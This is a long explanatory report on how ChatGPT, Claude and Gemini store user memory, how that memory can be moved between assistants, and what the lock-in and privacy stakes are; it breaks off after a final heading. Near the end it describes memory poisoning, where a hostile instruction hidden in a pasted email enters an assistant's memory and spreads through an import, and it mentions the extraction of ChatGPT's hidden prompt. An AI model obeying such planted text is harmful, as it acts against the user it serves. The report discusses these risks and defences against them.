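# Memory Portability and Lock-in in AI Assistants: Data Feedback Loops and the Risk of Stagnation

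## What an AI assistant remembers and why leaving it has a cost

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini store notes about their users and draw on those notes in later conversations. These notes, known as the assistant's memory, include what a user has stated and what the system has inferred, and they grow with use. A user who switches to another assistant may have to start again with little or none of this memory.

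Suppose a freelance translator has used ChatGPT nearly every day for a year. She has told it her clients' names, her rates, which spelling each client prefers and that she doesn't own a car. A colleague tells her that a rival assistant handles Portuguese better, so she tries it for an afternoon. The drafts are good, but they use American spelling and the wrong form of address. She spends much of the afternoon explaining things she told ChatGPT months ago, and by evening she can't tell whether the rival is worse or just new to her.

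### The model and the software around it

A year of conversation with an AI assistant almost never changes the underlying model. A language model is a set of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer fixes during training and which are normally the same for every user. Chatting does not alter them, as Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an article for the law firm ZwillGen. Instead, the application saves text about the user and gives it to the model again when needed. Even within one conversation, the application typically sends the earlier messages, or a shortened version of them, with each new one. Without this, the model would treat every message as the start of a new conversation, a limitation that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has compared to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

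The context is everything the model receives when it answers: the question, earlier messages, files, instructions and any memory. The harness is the software that assembles the context, stores the memory and runs tools such as web search. In *The shifting locus of AI portability*, the Data Transfer Initiative, which works on moving personal data between services, points out that a model has only the context and its own weights to work from. So whatever makes the translator's ChatGPT different from her neighbour's must be in material that the harness can fetch.

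Someone who wants to leave an assistant can in principle take stored text anywhere, whereas nobody could extract a year of one person's use from a model's shared weights. In practice, moving the data is difficult because the large providers sell the model and harness as a single service, and the Data Transfer Initiative finds it unclear where all the personal data in such a service is stored.

### The layers of stored material

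The simplest layer is saved facts, which are short notes that the user asks the assistant to keep or that the system writes unprompted. Google's help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Remember that I don't own a car." Custom instructions are a separate layer of standing guidance written by the user, such as to use British spelling or keep replies short.

The user writes none of the text in an automatic summary. ChatGPT runs a background process that reads across many conversations and keeps a running account of the user. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the current version, describes how a note that the user is going to Singapore in July is revised after the trip to say that the user went. Users can read and correct the resulting summary, but it may leave out details that ChatGPT can still draw on, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*.

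Besides using summaries, the harness can search the past chats themselves for relevant passages and add them to the context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *The Memory Walled Garden* (2025), an essay from the Social Science Research Council, treats this chat history as much richer than any list of facts. For instance, a long research project may span dozens of conversations without anyone recording its details as a memory.

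Many users also sort their work into projects, each with its own files and conversations. Claude gives every project a separate memory, and ChatGPT has a similar optional setting. The translator might keep one client's glossary in a project, where it would never affect her other work.

Connected accounts give an assistant material it did not collect itself, such as email, photographs and search history. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), who runs the Gemini app at Google, describes queuing in a tyre shop without knowing his minivan's licence plate number. He asked Gemini, which read the number from a picture in Google Photos. Gemini had already suggested all-weather tyres, citing the family's road trips to Oklahoma.

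The same fact is often stored in several of these places. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app, because either step alone leaves a copy that Gemini can still access. This also matters to someone who is leaving, since a copy of the saved facts will contain a client's name but perhaps nothing from the forty conversations about how that client likes things done.

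### How one remark changes a later answer

The earliest version of ChatGPT's memory shows the mechanism most plainly. In February 2024 the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print the hidden instructions that precede every conversation. As Willison (2024) reported in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, they described a tool named "bio", to which the model could send any text worth keeping. Suppose the translator mentioned her lack of a car to that version:

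1. In March she asks how to reach a conference in Leeds and adds that she doesn't drive or own a car. The harness passes her message to the model, together with the description of the tool.
2. The model answers her question and also sends a short note to the tool: the user does not own a car.
3. The harness stores the note under her account.
4. In June she opens a new chat and asks for ideas for a weekend away, without a word about transport. The harness places the stored note in the context along with her question.
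5. The model, whose weights are the same as in March, now has both pieces of text to work from and suggests towns with a railway station.

OpenAI has since changed the second and fourth steps. The early system relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something. The background process now also picks up what people mention in passing. The harness has also become more selective. In October 2025, *The Memory Walled Garden* estimated that ChatGPT inserted the user's last 20 to 40 conversations into each new one. OpenAI now says ChatGPT searches for relevant material when doing so is likely to improve the response.

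An assistant saves and reuses mistaken inferences in the same way. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system wrongly infers that the user no longer has the allergy and saves that inference, which makes every later restaurant suggestion worse. In Woodward's milder example, an assistant could infer from hundreds of photographs taken at a golf course that a parent loves golf, when the parent only goes there to be with a son. A year's memory will contain some errors like these, and starting over at least removes them.

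### What it means to leave

Five terms describe the translator's position, and people often run them together.

Portability is the ability to copy one's data from one service and use it in another. For example, a user might download her ChatGPT memory on Monday and load it into Claude. If a client changes a deadline on Tuesday and she tells only ChatGPT, Claude will still have the old date, because the copy does not update.

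Interoperability is the ability of separate services to work together continuously. If both assistants read and wrote one shared memory, Claude would have the new deadline as soon as ChatGPT recorded it. The Model Context Protocol, a technical standard that New America's *AI Agents and Memory* compares to a USB-C plug, already connects assistants to calendars, email and file storage. *The Memory Walled Garden* argued in 2025 that the same protocol could carry memory between assistants, but that the companies did not permit it.

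A switching cost is the money, time or quality a user loses by changing provider. Hers is perhaps two weeks of repeated explanations and some poor drafts. She is locked in only if she would prefer Claude but stays with ChatGPT to avoid that cost. If she stays because she likes ChatGPT better, she has a switching cost but is not locked in. This makes lock-in hard to measure, since either reason could explain why few users leave a provider.

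She could also keep both assistants, using ChatGPT for letters and Claude for translation. Regularly using more than one competing service is called multi-homing. She then doesn't have to choose between them, but each assistant builds up only part of the record.

### From saved notes to whole histories

Memory of this sort is recent. OpenAI began testing saved memories with a small share of ChatGPT users on 13 February 2024, as it announced in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). It offered them to both free and paying users by that September. In February 2025, Google enabled Gemini to recall subscribers' past conversations, according to Citron (2025), in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*. OpenAI followed on 10 April 2025, extending ChatGPT's memory from the saved list to all of a paying user's past chats. Free users got a lighter version in June.

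Anthropic was more cautious. When Claude first gained access to old conversations in August 2025, it searched them only on request. Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* contrasted this with both rivals. That same month, Google began turning on Gemini's use of past chats by default (9to5Google, 2025). Claude's persistent memory reached all users, free and paid, in March 2026, according to Syracuse University.

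The notes have improved in quality as well as reach. OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory in June 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). On OpenAI's tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8%, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3% (Windows Report, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*). A memory that works better is worth more to its user, so she gives up more by leaving it.

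In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude's memory from summaries written after conversations ended to separate topics saved while the user chats. Claude also shares these topics with Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating longer tasks, as McNeal (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat*. Even this change within one company risked losing some memories. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* advised users who thought Claude had forgotten something to export their old memory by 9 September and paste the missing part back in.

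Gemini's latest addition, a page where users can read and edit what the system has noted about them, arrived in November, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*. The three products now look a good deal alike:

| Assistant | Notes the system writes | Past chats | Connected accounts | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary that a background process keeps revising; some users can return to the older list of saved facts | Draws on them unprompted when they seem relevant | Gmail and other apps, depending on plan and region | OpenAI |
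| Claude | Separate topics, saved during the chat; health, religion, politics and similar subjects only if the user opts in | Searches them on request, on paid plans | Gmail and Google Drive | Anthropic; McNeal |
| Gemini | A summary sorted into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences; officially for adult subscribers in the United States | Draws on them unprompted, with an off switch | Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, if the user links them | Keverenge; Google |

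All three companies let users take at least some of this material away, and some also offer tools for bringing it in.

### Two claims about data and progress

Leaving the assistant would set the translator back a couple of weeks. Whether such setbacks matter to anyone else depends largely on how AI products improve, and two economic claims support different responses to them.

One claim is that centralised systems, which a single operator can change alone, benefit from a data feedback loop, in which use of the product yields data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more use. The strong form is that the leading service eventually gets so far ahead that newer firms cannot catch up, however good their ideas. OpenAI offered customers a mild version in April 2025: "The more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes." Anyone who believes the strong version has a reason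 to want memory opened up before newer firms fall too far behind.

The other claim is that distributed ecosystems fragment and then stagnate, because a change takes effect only as independent parties each adopt it. A memory format shared by dozens of assistants would be this kind of system. If one developer found a better way to mark facts that expire, like a trip to Singapore, it would do little for users until the other assistants supported it, and some developers might develop their own formats in the meantime. If both claims are right, the obvious remedy for lock-in would slow improvements to the product that users wanted to be free to leave.

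Both arguments are clearer when "user data" is divided into two kinds. A person's own record improves the product for that person, while the pooled conversations of millions can improve it for everyone. Woodward's licence plate illustrates the difference. He writes that Google does not train Gemini directly on his photographs but does train it on prompts and replies, after filtering or obscuring personal details. Gemini can therefore get better at finding plate numbers without learning his. If he switched to another assistant, he would want to take his number with him, though it would be of no use to that assistant's other customers. Google would keep the model's improved ability to find plate numbers.

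Sharing all users' data would be a far larger step than portability. It would give rivals the data to build the skill themselves, but it would also expose the conversations of people who had never asked to move. Portability could save the translator her two weeks, but it might leave the incumbent's advantage from pooled data almost untouched. It would start to have effects similar to full sharing only if users moved in very large numbers and allowed their new provider to train on what they brought.

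## What can be copied from one assistant to another

ChatGPT has no button that sends its memory of the translator to Claude or Gemini, so she has to move it by hand. She can ask ChatGPT to write out that memory and paste the answer into the new assistant, which transfers ChatGPT's conclusions about her. To transfer the conversations behind those conclusions, she can download an archive of her old chats and upload that.

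### Asking the old assistant to write it out

Anthropic had a tool for the first method on its website by 5 March 2026, and Google added one to Gemini three weeks later. To move from ChatGPT to Claude, the translator would follow the steps in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*:

1. She opens Claude's settings, selects "Start import" and copies a prompt that Anthropic has written for the purpose.
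2. She pastes the prompt into a chat with ChatGPT. It is a request to list every stored memory, plus anything else ChatGPT has learned from past conversations, with dates and in her own words where possible. The list should include her instructions, personal details, projects, tools and corrections, with nothing summarised or left out.
3. ChatGPT replies with a block of text. She can cut anything that she would rather leave behind.
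4. She pastes the text into Claude and clicks "Add to memory". Claude picks out what it treats as key information and saves it as separate entries, which she can then read and correct.

Anthropic says in *Switch to Claude without starting over* that importing memory takes under a minute. In *Claude Import Memory Is Just a Prompt, Not a Migration*, the software engineer Jimenez (2026) objects that the whole mechanism is a prompt and that anyone could have done the same in 2023. He is right about the mechanism, but because it is only a prompt, it works with almost any assistant that can describe its own memory, and OpenAI doesn't have to build anything or give permission. However, a model composes the answer the user gets, so it may differ from what the old service has stored.

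Gemini's version, announced on 26 March (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*), works in nearly the same way. Google supplies a prompt, the user pastes the other assistant's reply into Gemini's settings, and Gemini opens a new chat containing the details so it can draw on them later.

To move memories from Claude to ChatGPT, a user can copy the text from the memory page in Claude's settings or ask Claude to write out its memories word for word. OpenAI's account-transfer instructions include no matching import form for ChatGPT's general memory, but a user can paste the list into a chat and ask ChatGPT to remember it.

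### Uploading the old chats

Google introduced the second method on the same day as the first. The translator would request an export in ChatGPT's data controls, wait for a link to download the ZIP file, and upload it to Gemini without unpacking it. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* also gives instructions for Claude, where users can choose a range of dates to export. The imported chats appear in Gemini's menu with a special icon, and the translator can search them, continue them or delete the whole batch.

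Gemini imports only the text of conversations, not images, generated files or project files, according to Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini*. Google also uses imported chats to improve its services, which includes training its AI models. A year of ChatGPT conversations can therefore improve the translator's own experience and also contribute to across-user learning, meaning improvements for all Gemini users.

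Someone with two ChatGPT accounts can't merge their chat histories. According to OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*, the user can unpack an export from one account and upload the conversation file to a new chat in the other, where ChatGPT will use it as a reference. The old conversations don't appear in the new account's sidebar, and saved memories, custom instructions and files don't transfer. If the conversation file is too large, OpenAI advises splitting it or uploading only the conversations that matter.

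Google was still promoting both of its methods on 19 November, in *ICYMI* (2026). The main consumer options in late 2026 compare as follows:

| Assistant | Written-out memory | Old chats from elsewhere | Limits and delays | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Import form in settings | The memory import form takes pasted text only | All plans, including free; web and desktop; up to 24 hours for a few organisations on the older memory system | Anthropic |
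| Gemini | Import form in settings | ZIP files of up to 5 GB, five a day | Adults with personal accounts and personalisation switched on; an archive can take up to a day | Google |
| ChatGPT | The user can paste it into a chat | An exported file, as reference material in one conversation | Personal accounts; no self-service export from Business or Enterprise workspaces | OpenAI |

At launch, Google did not offer either Gemini tool in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland, all of which give people some legal right to take their data elsewhere. Google's general page on switching now mentions only that availability varies. According to Meta's help pages, users of its AI app and smart glasses can export their data as HTML or as JSON, a common format for structured data.

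The Data Transfer Initiative described this progress in September 2026 as "inconsistent and very incomplete". The table shows some of this inconsistency. A person moving from ChatGPT to Gemini can bring a summary and an archive, but has to find a workaround when moving the other way.

### Measuring what survives

An import can finish without an error message and still leave the new assistant much less helpful than the old one. Transfer fidelity is the share of a memory's usefulness that survives a move. One way to put a number on it is to give the new assistant the same tasks three times: with no memory, with the imported memory, and with everything the old assistant had to work from. Then:

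*fidelity = (quality with the import − quality with no memory) ÷ (quality with the full record − quality with no memory)*

Suppose Claude drafts 20 letters for the translator. With no memory, 4 need no correction. With her pasted list, 12 need none, and with ChatGPT's full record, all 20 would need none. The import produced 8 of a possible 16 improvements, so its fidelity is 50%. Claude writes the letters in all three cases, so any difference in skill between Claude and ChatGPT doesn't affect the result. Fidelity would be negative if mistakes in the imported notes made the drafts worse than those written with no memory.

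The third case is difficult to run because no outsider can give Claude everything OpenAI stores about a real person. A tester could instead invent a user, write all of her conversations and keep the correct answers for comparison. Anthropic and Google give no fidelity figures in their instructions.

The available evidence is a journalist's trial, described in Tom's Guide's *Google just fixed the biggest problem with leaving ChatGPT*. Amanda Caswell used both of Gemini's import methods on the day they came out. With the pasted summary, Gemini adopted her preferred tone and structure at once, and she felt as though she were using ChatGPT inside Gemini's interface. The archive worked less well because Gemini didn't reliably use her old chats in new answers, though she could search them. She sometimes had to name a restaurant or tourist attraction before it found the right conversation about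 a holiday. Some nuance was also lost, and she expected to spend time refining things.

This is one person's impression on one day, with no score and no comparison against Gemini without an import. But it suggests that the two methods fail in different ways, and tracing particular items through each one helps show why.

### Four items on the move

The translator once told ChatGPT that she doesn't own a car. If ChatGPT saved that as a note, it should appear in the written list. Claude may then discard it, because Anthropic designed Claude's memory to focus on work and warns that imported personal details unrelated to work may not be kept. The translator would have to add the fact again herself. Gemini suits such details better, since Sanglaji gives a sibling's name and the place where a user grew up as examples of what it will import. The archive preserves her original remark in a chat about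 a conference in Leeds. When she later asks for weekend ideas, the remark will help only if Gemini searches that chat.

**A learned writing preference.** British spelling is easy to move because one line can describe it and Anthropic's prompt covers corrections to the assistant's behaviour. Her clients' tastes are harder to move. Over forty conversations, she may have shown ChatGPT that one client likes warm openings but hates exclamation marks, except in birthday messages. A written list could reduce this to "prefers a friendly, professional tone", which is accurate but nearly useless. An archive would keep all the drafts and her corrections, but the new assistant would have to find the right ones and work out the rule again.

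Suppose a user's project for one client contains a glossary, a style guide and several months of chats. If she asks the assistant to list what it remembers, the list may describe the project and its aims, but it won't include the glossary file. Gemini's archive import also excludes project files, so she has to save them and upload them again. Where a project has its own memory, a list requested in an ordinary chat may also omit what the assistant learned inside the project. Someone with ten client projects would be wise to repeat the request in each one.

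**An inference she never saw.** Suppose ChatGPT has inferred from her questions about late invoices that she is short of money, and now suggests cheap hotels without explaining why. The summary she can read may omit this inference. The written list could also omit it, show it to her for the first time, or contain a new guess that ChatGPT made while answering the prompt and had never acted on.

Anthropic's prompt ends by asking the model to confirm that the list is complete. This is a weak check, because the model that produced the list is also the one confirming it. If the harness has fetched only some of the stored memories, the model cannot detect what is missing.

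In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, the essayist Gaertner (2026) examined the example text in Google's launch demonstration, a pasted "User Onboarding Memory Log". He points out that a system, not a person, assembled the log from months of passing remarks. Much of such a log consists of the system's inferences about what a person meant, and moving the log can make them harder to question. In ChatGPT, the idea that the translator is short of money sits alongside the conversations about invoices, but in Claude it would be a plain entry with no history, and Claude would have little reason to doubt it. An archive, by contrast, transfers the conversations about invoices without the conclusion, so Gemini might instead infer that she needs help with bookkeeping.

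Using both methods would give the new assistant the conclusions and the means to check them, though neither Google nor Anthropic describes an automatic comparison of the two. Even a careful user should expect to lose some information, because Anthropic describes memory imports as experimental and warns that Claude may not always absorb them. Shanklin (2026) is more optimistic in *Here's How To Switch From ChatGPT To Claude Without Losing Any Information*, calling the process simple for anyone who knows where to look.

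### A single copy and continuing synchronisation

Both methods produce a copy that starts going out of date immediately. The translator can export her chats and upload them to Gemini again. Google then adds the new conversations and overwrites the ones she imported before. But she has to remember to do this, and may have to wait up to a day each time.

In continuing synchronisation, software copies later changes across automatically. MemoryPlugin, a service that stores people's chats so that several assistants can recall them, offers both this and one-time import. Users can upload a file once, or use a browser extension that keeps capturing new chats. A third company would then hold the translator's conversations. Other projects aim at common formats, such as the conversation schema in the Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability*, but a shared format alone does not keep two copies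 up to date.

The most complete transfers in 2026 are between tools for programmers. OpenAI's Codex is a coding agent, and agents are AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Codex can import a user's written instructions, settings, connections to outside services, reusable skills and last 30 days of sessions from other agents, according to OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex*. Vaughan's *The /import Expansion in v0.145* (2026) reports that in July, Codex also began to import project memories from Anthropic's Claude Code and the coding tool Cursor. These memories are what an agent has learned about a project, such as its naming conventions and design decisions. Vaughan notes that programmers previously lost them whenever they switched tools.

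Codex can do this mostly because Claude Code leaves its files on the user's own computer and in the project folder, where Codex can read them without Anthropic's help. The translator's ChatGPT memory is on OpenAI's servers, so Gemini can't open it in the same way. Where an assistant stores its notes may therefore matter as much to portability as whether its developer provides an export button.

In August, OpenAI brought the import to the ChatGPT desktop app and added Claude Cowork to the list. The technology site KOCPC reported that an optional setting called "Keep Import Sync" lets ChatGPT pick up later changes to the imported work. OpenAI had not specified which types of data are synced. This is closer to continuous transfer than anything Gemini or Claude offers for ordinary memory, but it appears to sync changes only into ChatGPT, not back out.

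Local files don't guarantee a perfect copy either. OpenAI tells users to check permissions, sign-in details and hooks (small scripts that run automatically at set points), because a hook may behave differently in Codex. Some items have no direct equivalent, and Codex offers to work through those in a new conversation. Copies can be incomplete even within one company's products. Anthropic says that when Claude's desktop app copies a user's work from one configuration to another, it leaves behind sign-ins for connected services, files attached to coding sessions, and permanent permissions. Leaving out sign-ins and permissions can be sensible, because a new setup that silently inherited them could act on a user's accounts without the user's renewed approval.

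### What developers cannot take with them

Many companies build their own products on a provider's model, which their software reaches through an application programming interface (API). In its simplest form, the API takes in text and returns text, so a developer who saves both has a transcript to give to another provider's model. Earendil, which makes such products, complained in *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (30 July 2026) that the large providers were moving away from this arrangement. A session, the record of one piece of work with a model, now comes back as a mixture of readable text and material that only the provider can use.

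Under Earendil's modest standard for portability, a developer should be able to export a session, cancel access to the old provider and continue with a new one. The new model doesn't have to produce the same words, but it should have enough information to understand what happened and carry on. Earendil also wants users to be able to see what the model saw, work out afterwards why it acted as it did, and delete every copy on the provider's servers. Four kinds of material make these goals hard to meet.

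Developers pay for a model's reasoning, the intermediate text it generates before answering, but generally can't read it in its original form. OpenAI either keeps the reasoning on its servers or returns it encrypted, and the developer's software must send the encrypted text back unchanged with the next request. Anthropic also returns the full reasoning encrypted, sometimes with a readable summary by another model. A rival's model can't use the encrypted version, and Anthropic's own models can't always use it either. Earendil reports that Anthropic ties the reasoning to the model that produced it and tells developers to remove it when switching models.

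If developers can drop the reasoning when they move between two Claude models, a session can evidently continue without it, though perhaps less well.

Losing search results may do more damage. When a provider runs a web search for the model, the developer gets the answer, the citations and sometimes a list of URLs, but not the full text that the model read. If a user then asks a different model to compare two of the sources and check a disputed number, the new model has to fetch the pages again, and they may have changed or disappeared. The translator would have the same problem if she had used ChatGPT to research Portuguese legal terms, since Gemini imports the text of the chat but not the pages ChatGPT read.

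When a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the provider can compress the earlier part, which is called compaction. Some providers return the compressed version in a form that only they can decrypt. Developers who kept the full transcript can compress it again for another model. Without that transcript, they have no readable record of the earlier work.

The provider may hold the only complete transcript of a conversation. A developer can send a short identifier for the previous response instead of resending the whole conversation, and the provider looks up the rest. According to Earendil, OpenAI's Responses API stores responses for at least 30 days by default, while Google's Interactions API keeps them for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on its free tier. If the developer's software has saved only the user's messages and the final answers, no other company can use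 the identifier to retrieve the rest.

Earendil acknowledges that some of these designs have benefits. With server storage, an application sends less data, and the provider can preserve the reasoning and the state of any tools between steps and reuse earlier computation more easily. Encryption can also protect privacy. If a developer tells OpenAI not to store a session, OpenAI decrypts the returned reasoning in memory for the next request and does not keep it. For customers who require that nothing be retained, this is better than storage on OpenAI's servers.

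Earendil replies that this encryption hides the reasoning from the user, not from the provider, which holds the keys. If the provider returned the text, there would be nothing to encrypt. The leading labs maintain that they have legitimate reasons to keep raw reasoning private. A better file format could not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether the text should be readable at all.

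The case for withholding search results is weaker. Convenience is a reason for a provider to run the search itself, but not to refuse a developer who asks for the retrieved passages. Earendil proposes an optional full export of the queries, passages, times and filtering steps. Anyone who doesn't choose it would still get the same short citations.

Developers can already avoid part of the problem by switching off server storage, saving complete transcripts and running searches in their own software, where they can record every page the model reads. They then have to do work that the provider would have done, and they still cannot access the original reasoning of closed models.

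## Should an assistant's memory of a person move with them?

The case for letting the translator take ChatGPT's memory of her to Claude rests on two premises, both partly true. One is that she has a claim to the record because it comes from her own words and effort. The other is that being able to move it protects her, because she can leave without starting again if OpenAI does something she dislikes.

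### Whose words are in the record

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what ChatGPT writes down about people. The researchers recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, each with at least 100 conversations. Participants obtained their chat histories from OpenAI using their right of access under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and donated them to the study. The histories showed when ChatGPT wrote to its memory, so the researchers could compare every note with the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 notes in the histories of 65 of the 80 participants.

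Of those notes, 84 (about 4%) followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without a detectable request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found nearly the same share, over 95%, in data from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

The wording still came largely from the users. On average, 84% of the words in a note also appeared in the person's history, which included ChatGPT's earlier notes. The overlap was 63% when the researchers counted only what the person had typed in the same conversation. They also had GPT-4o judge whether each note followed from the history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were probably too low, because GPT-4o couldn't see files that people had uploaded.

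The premise is mostly right that the translator supplied the words, but less right about her effort. She typed the raw material while trying to get letters written, and never set out to compile a profile of herself.

She might be surprised by what is in it. Dash and colleagues found that 28% of the notes contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. Seven per cent contained data in categories the GDPR specially protects, most often health, although OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless asked. The researchers also found something psychological in 52% of the notes, usually a desire or goal. One note described a user's fear of failure in major career decisions.

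These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o did the sorting, and it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on the legal categories and 93% on the psychological ones. The sample is also small, and the notes predate OpenAI's rebuild of memory in June 2026. But the percentages are enough to show that an export would contain much more than spelling preferences.

### Who has a claim to an inference

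One participant asked ChatGPT for "bands like Nirvana", and it saved its own inference, "User likes Nirvana." OpenAI could argue that such inferences are its own work, much as an accountant returns a client's receipts but keeps her working notes.

The comparison helps OpenAI less than it seems to. The note is about the user, it shapes the answers he gets, and he is best placed to say whether it is true. Those are good reasons to let him read, correct, delete and copy it. OpenAI keeps its version when he takes a copy, so none of this requires settling who owns the note.

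A provider might still worry that exported notes would reveal how its memory system works. Dash and colleagues accidentally tested this while building a privacy tool. They gave open models either ten examples of ChatGPT's notes or extra training on about 87, all from five users, and asked the models to predict what ChatGPT would save. Two of the researchers judged the predictions highly similar to the real notes in 84% of cases with the ten examples and 78% with the extra training. A rival could evidently learn a lot from a few customers' exports. But a skill that can be imitated from ten examples is hard to keep secret anyway, so this seems a weak reason to withhold ordinary notes. It would be a better reason to withhold data that users don't need to take with them, such as a score predicting which subscribers are about to cancel.

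Advocates of portability have not drawn the boundary very clearly either. Riley (2025), in *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, sets out principles for the Data Transfer Initiative, which he directs. His definition of personal data covers what a user provides, the assistant's replies, activity records and outside data that a service uses for personalisation. It excludes anything combined with other users' data. The definition doesn't clearly cover conclusions the assistant draws but never states, though another of his principles includes personal data used to customise the service. The law also distinguishes between provided and inferred data, and may draw the line elsewhere.

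Any such claim is of limited use if the user can't see the inference. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July. They invented two people with unusual personal details, chatted as them, then questioned each assistant. Because the details were so unusual, an assistant that repeated one must have got it from the account. On average, the memory that users could inspect showed about 20% less than the assistants had stored.

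The translator may also not want every inference transferred with her memory. If ChatGPT has wrongly inferred that she is short of money, she has as much interest in leaving that inference behind as in finding out about it. Her claim is best understood as a right to see the inferences and choose which ones to take with her.

### Leaving a provider one no longer trusts

Riley's main argument is that lock-in weakens users' control over companies. Dissatisfied customers normally switch, and the risk of losing them gives a company a reason to behave well. If each assistant works well only because of what it has learned about its user, the threat to leave becomes less credible, and even people who never switch lose some protection. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) makes a similar case for portable memory, warning that lasting personal context could become concentrated in companies' proprietary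 systems.

A change in advertising shows why someone might want to leave an assistant. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States for adults on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, reports that OpenAI personalises these ads unless the user turns that setting off. If memory is also on, her earlier conversations and saved notes help determine which ads she sees. A user who confided in ChatGPT in 2025 did so before the ads began, and although she can't renegotiate the terms alone, she can leave.

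How much portability protects a person depends partly on which other providers she can move to. Every provider that Christakis compared reserves the right to have people read conversations, so someone leaving one of them to escape human review would gain little by moving her memory to another.

Moving a copy of the data also leaves the original with the old provider, so Riley pairs the right to transfer data with a right to delete it. But deletion can be incomplete, so leaving mainly stops the old provider from learning more. After Jarin and colleagues deleted the memories in their test accounts, all five assistants still disclosed some of the deleted details, though far fewer than before. Christakis adds that chats selected for human review can be kept for up to three years after the user deletes them.

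An export is also useful to people who keep using the same assistant. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) describes the imbalance that arises when one side can record, retrieve and combine a shared history far better than the other. In one example, a customer disputes a decision such as a refused loan, and the company cites old conversations as evidence while the customer has no comparable record. Dorri and Zwick argue that this memory power asymmetry exists even if the company never abuses it, since people who expect an assistant to remember everything may censor themselves. One of their remedies is equal access to the records. Their paper is theoretical and measures none of these effects, but the translator could easily apply this remedy by keeping a yearly archive while continuing to use ChatGPT.

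### What a transfer can expose

That archive would also gather much of her private life into one file. Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in 21% of the conversations they analysed. In *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), the peacebuilding adviser Lena Slachmuijlder calls a portable profile "a portable dossier" and imagines soldiers finding one on a phone at a checkpoint.

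OpenAI already holds the same material, so anyone who gets into the translator's account could read it without an export. The export adds a second copy that could leak. She can delete the file after uploading it, and a direct transfer between companies would avoid the file altogether, though someone would have to vet the recipient. Borem and Dusseault (2026), in *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability*, name lack of trust between services as one of the main barriers to such transfers. These precautions are probably enough for most people, but they are much less reassuring for someone who shares a computer with an abusive partner.

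Chats also contain facts about people who never agreed to share them. The translator's history includes her clients' rates, a colleague's divorce and perhaps whole contracts. She could legitimately tell Claude about her colleague in a new conversation, and people have long moved address books and email without asking everyone in them. But an archive also includes things she has forgotten typing. This seems tolerable for casual remarks but not for confidential documents, because a client who allowed her to use one company's service has not agreed to her using another's. She should remove confidential documents before uploading the archive.

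The new provider's terms may be worse than the old one's. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes a comparison of five major platforms in which most trained on consumers' chats by default. Terms can also be better, and people often move to escape bad ones. A transfer is unusual because it puts a year of disclosures under the new terms in one afternoon. Turning off training a week later may not undo training that has already happened, so the translator needs to check the settings before the transfer.

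The new assistant's abilities matter as well as its terms. In a small demonstration by Jarin and colleagues, Gemini could send email on a user's behalf and disclosed remembered facts to an outside recipient at a rate of 31.9%. A memory that was harmless in a chat-only assistant could become risky in one that writes to the user's clients.

Moving an assistant's memory also moves its errors. If the ratings in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* held for a list of 200 notes, about 18 would have weak support or none. That is a reason to read the list before importing it, but hardly one to throw away the other 182 notes.

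Hostile instructions are harder to spot because a language model receives both information and commands as text. If someone pastes in an email with a sentence aimed at AI assistants, that sentence could enter the memory and later reach another assistant through an import. Jarin and colleagues tested an innocent version of this by pasting in documents that happened to contain phrases such as "remember", as ordinary notes and forwarded emails often do. This increased the storage of sensitive details by 25% in Copilot, 15% in Claude and 10% in Gemini, compared with normal conversation.

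The same danger exists whenever an assistant reads a web page or an inbox, but an import can make one bad sentence permanent. The receiving service can reduce the risk by treating imported text purely as information about the user and by showing her each entry before saving it. Neither measure removes the risk entirely, because a false preference can look just like a real one.

### Selective Memory and the limits of keywords

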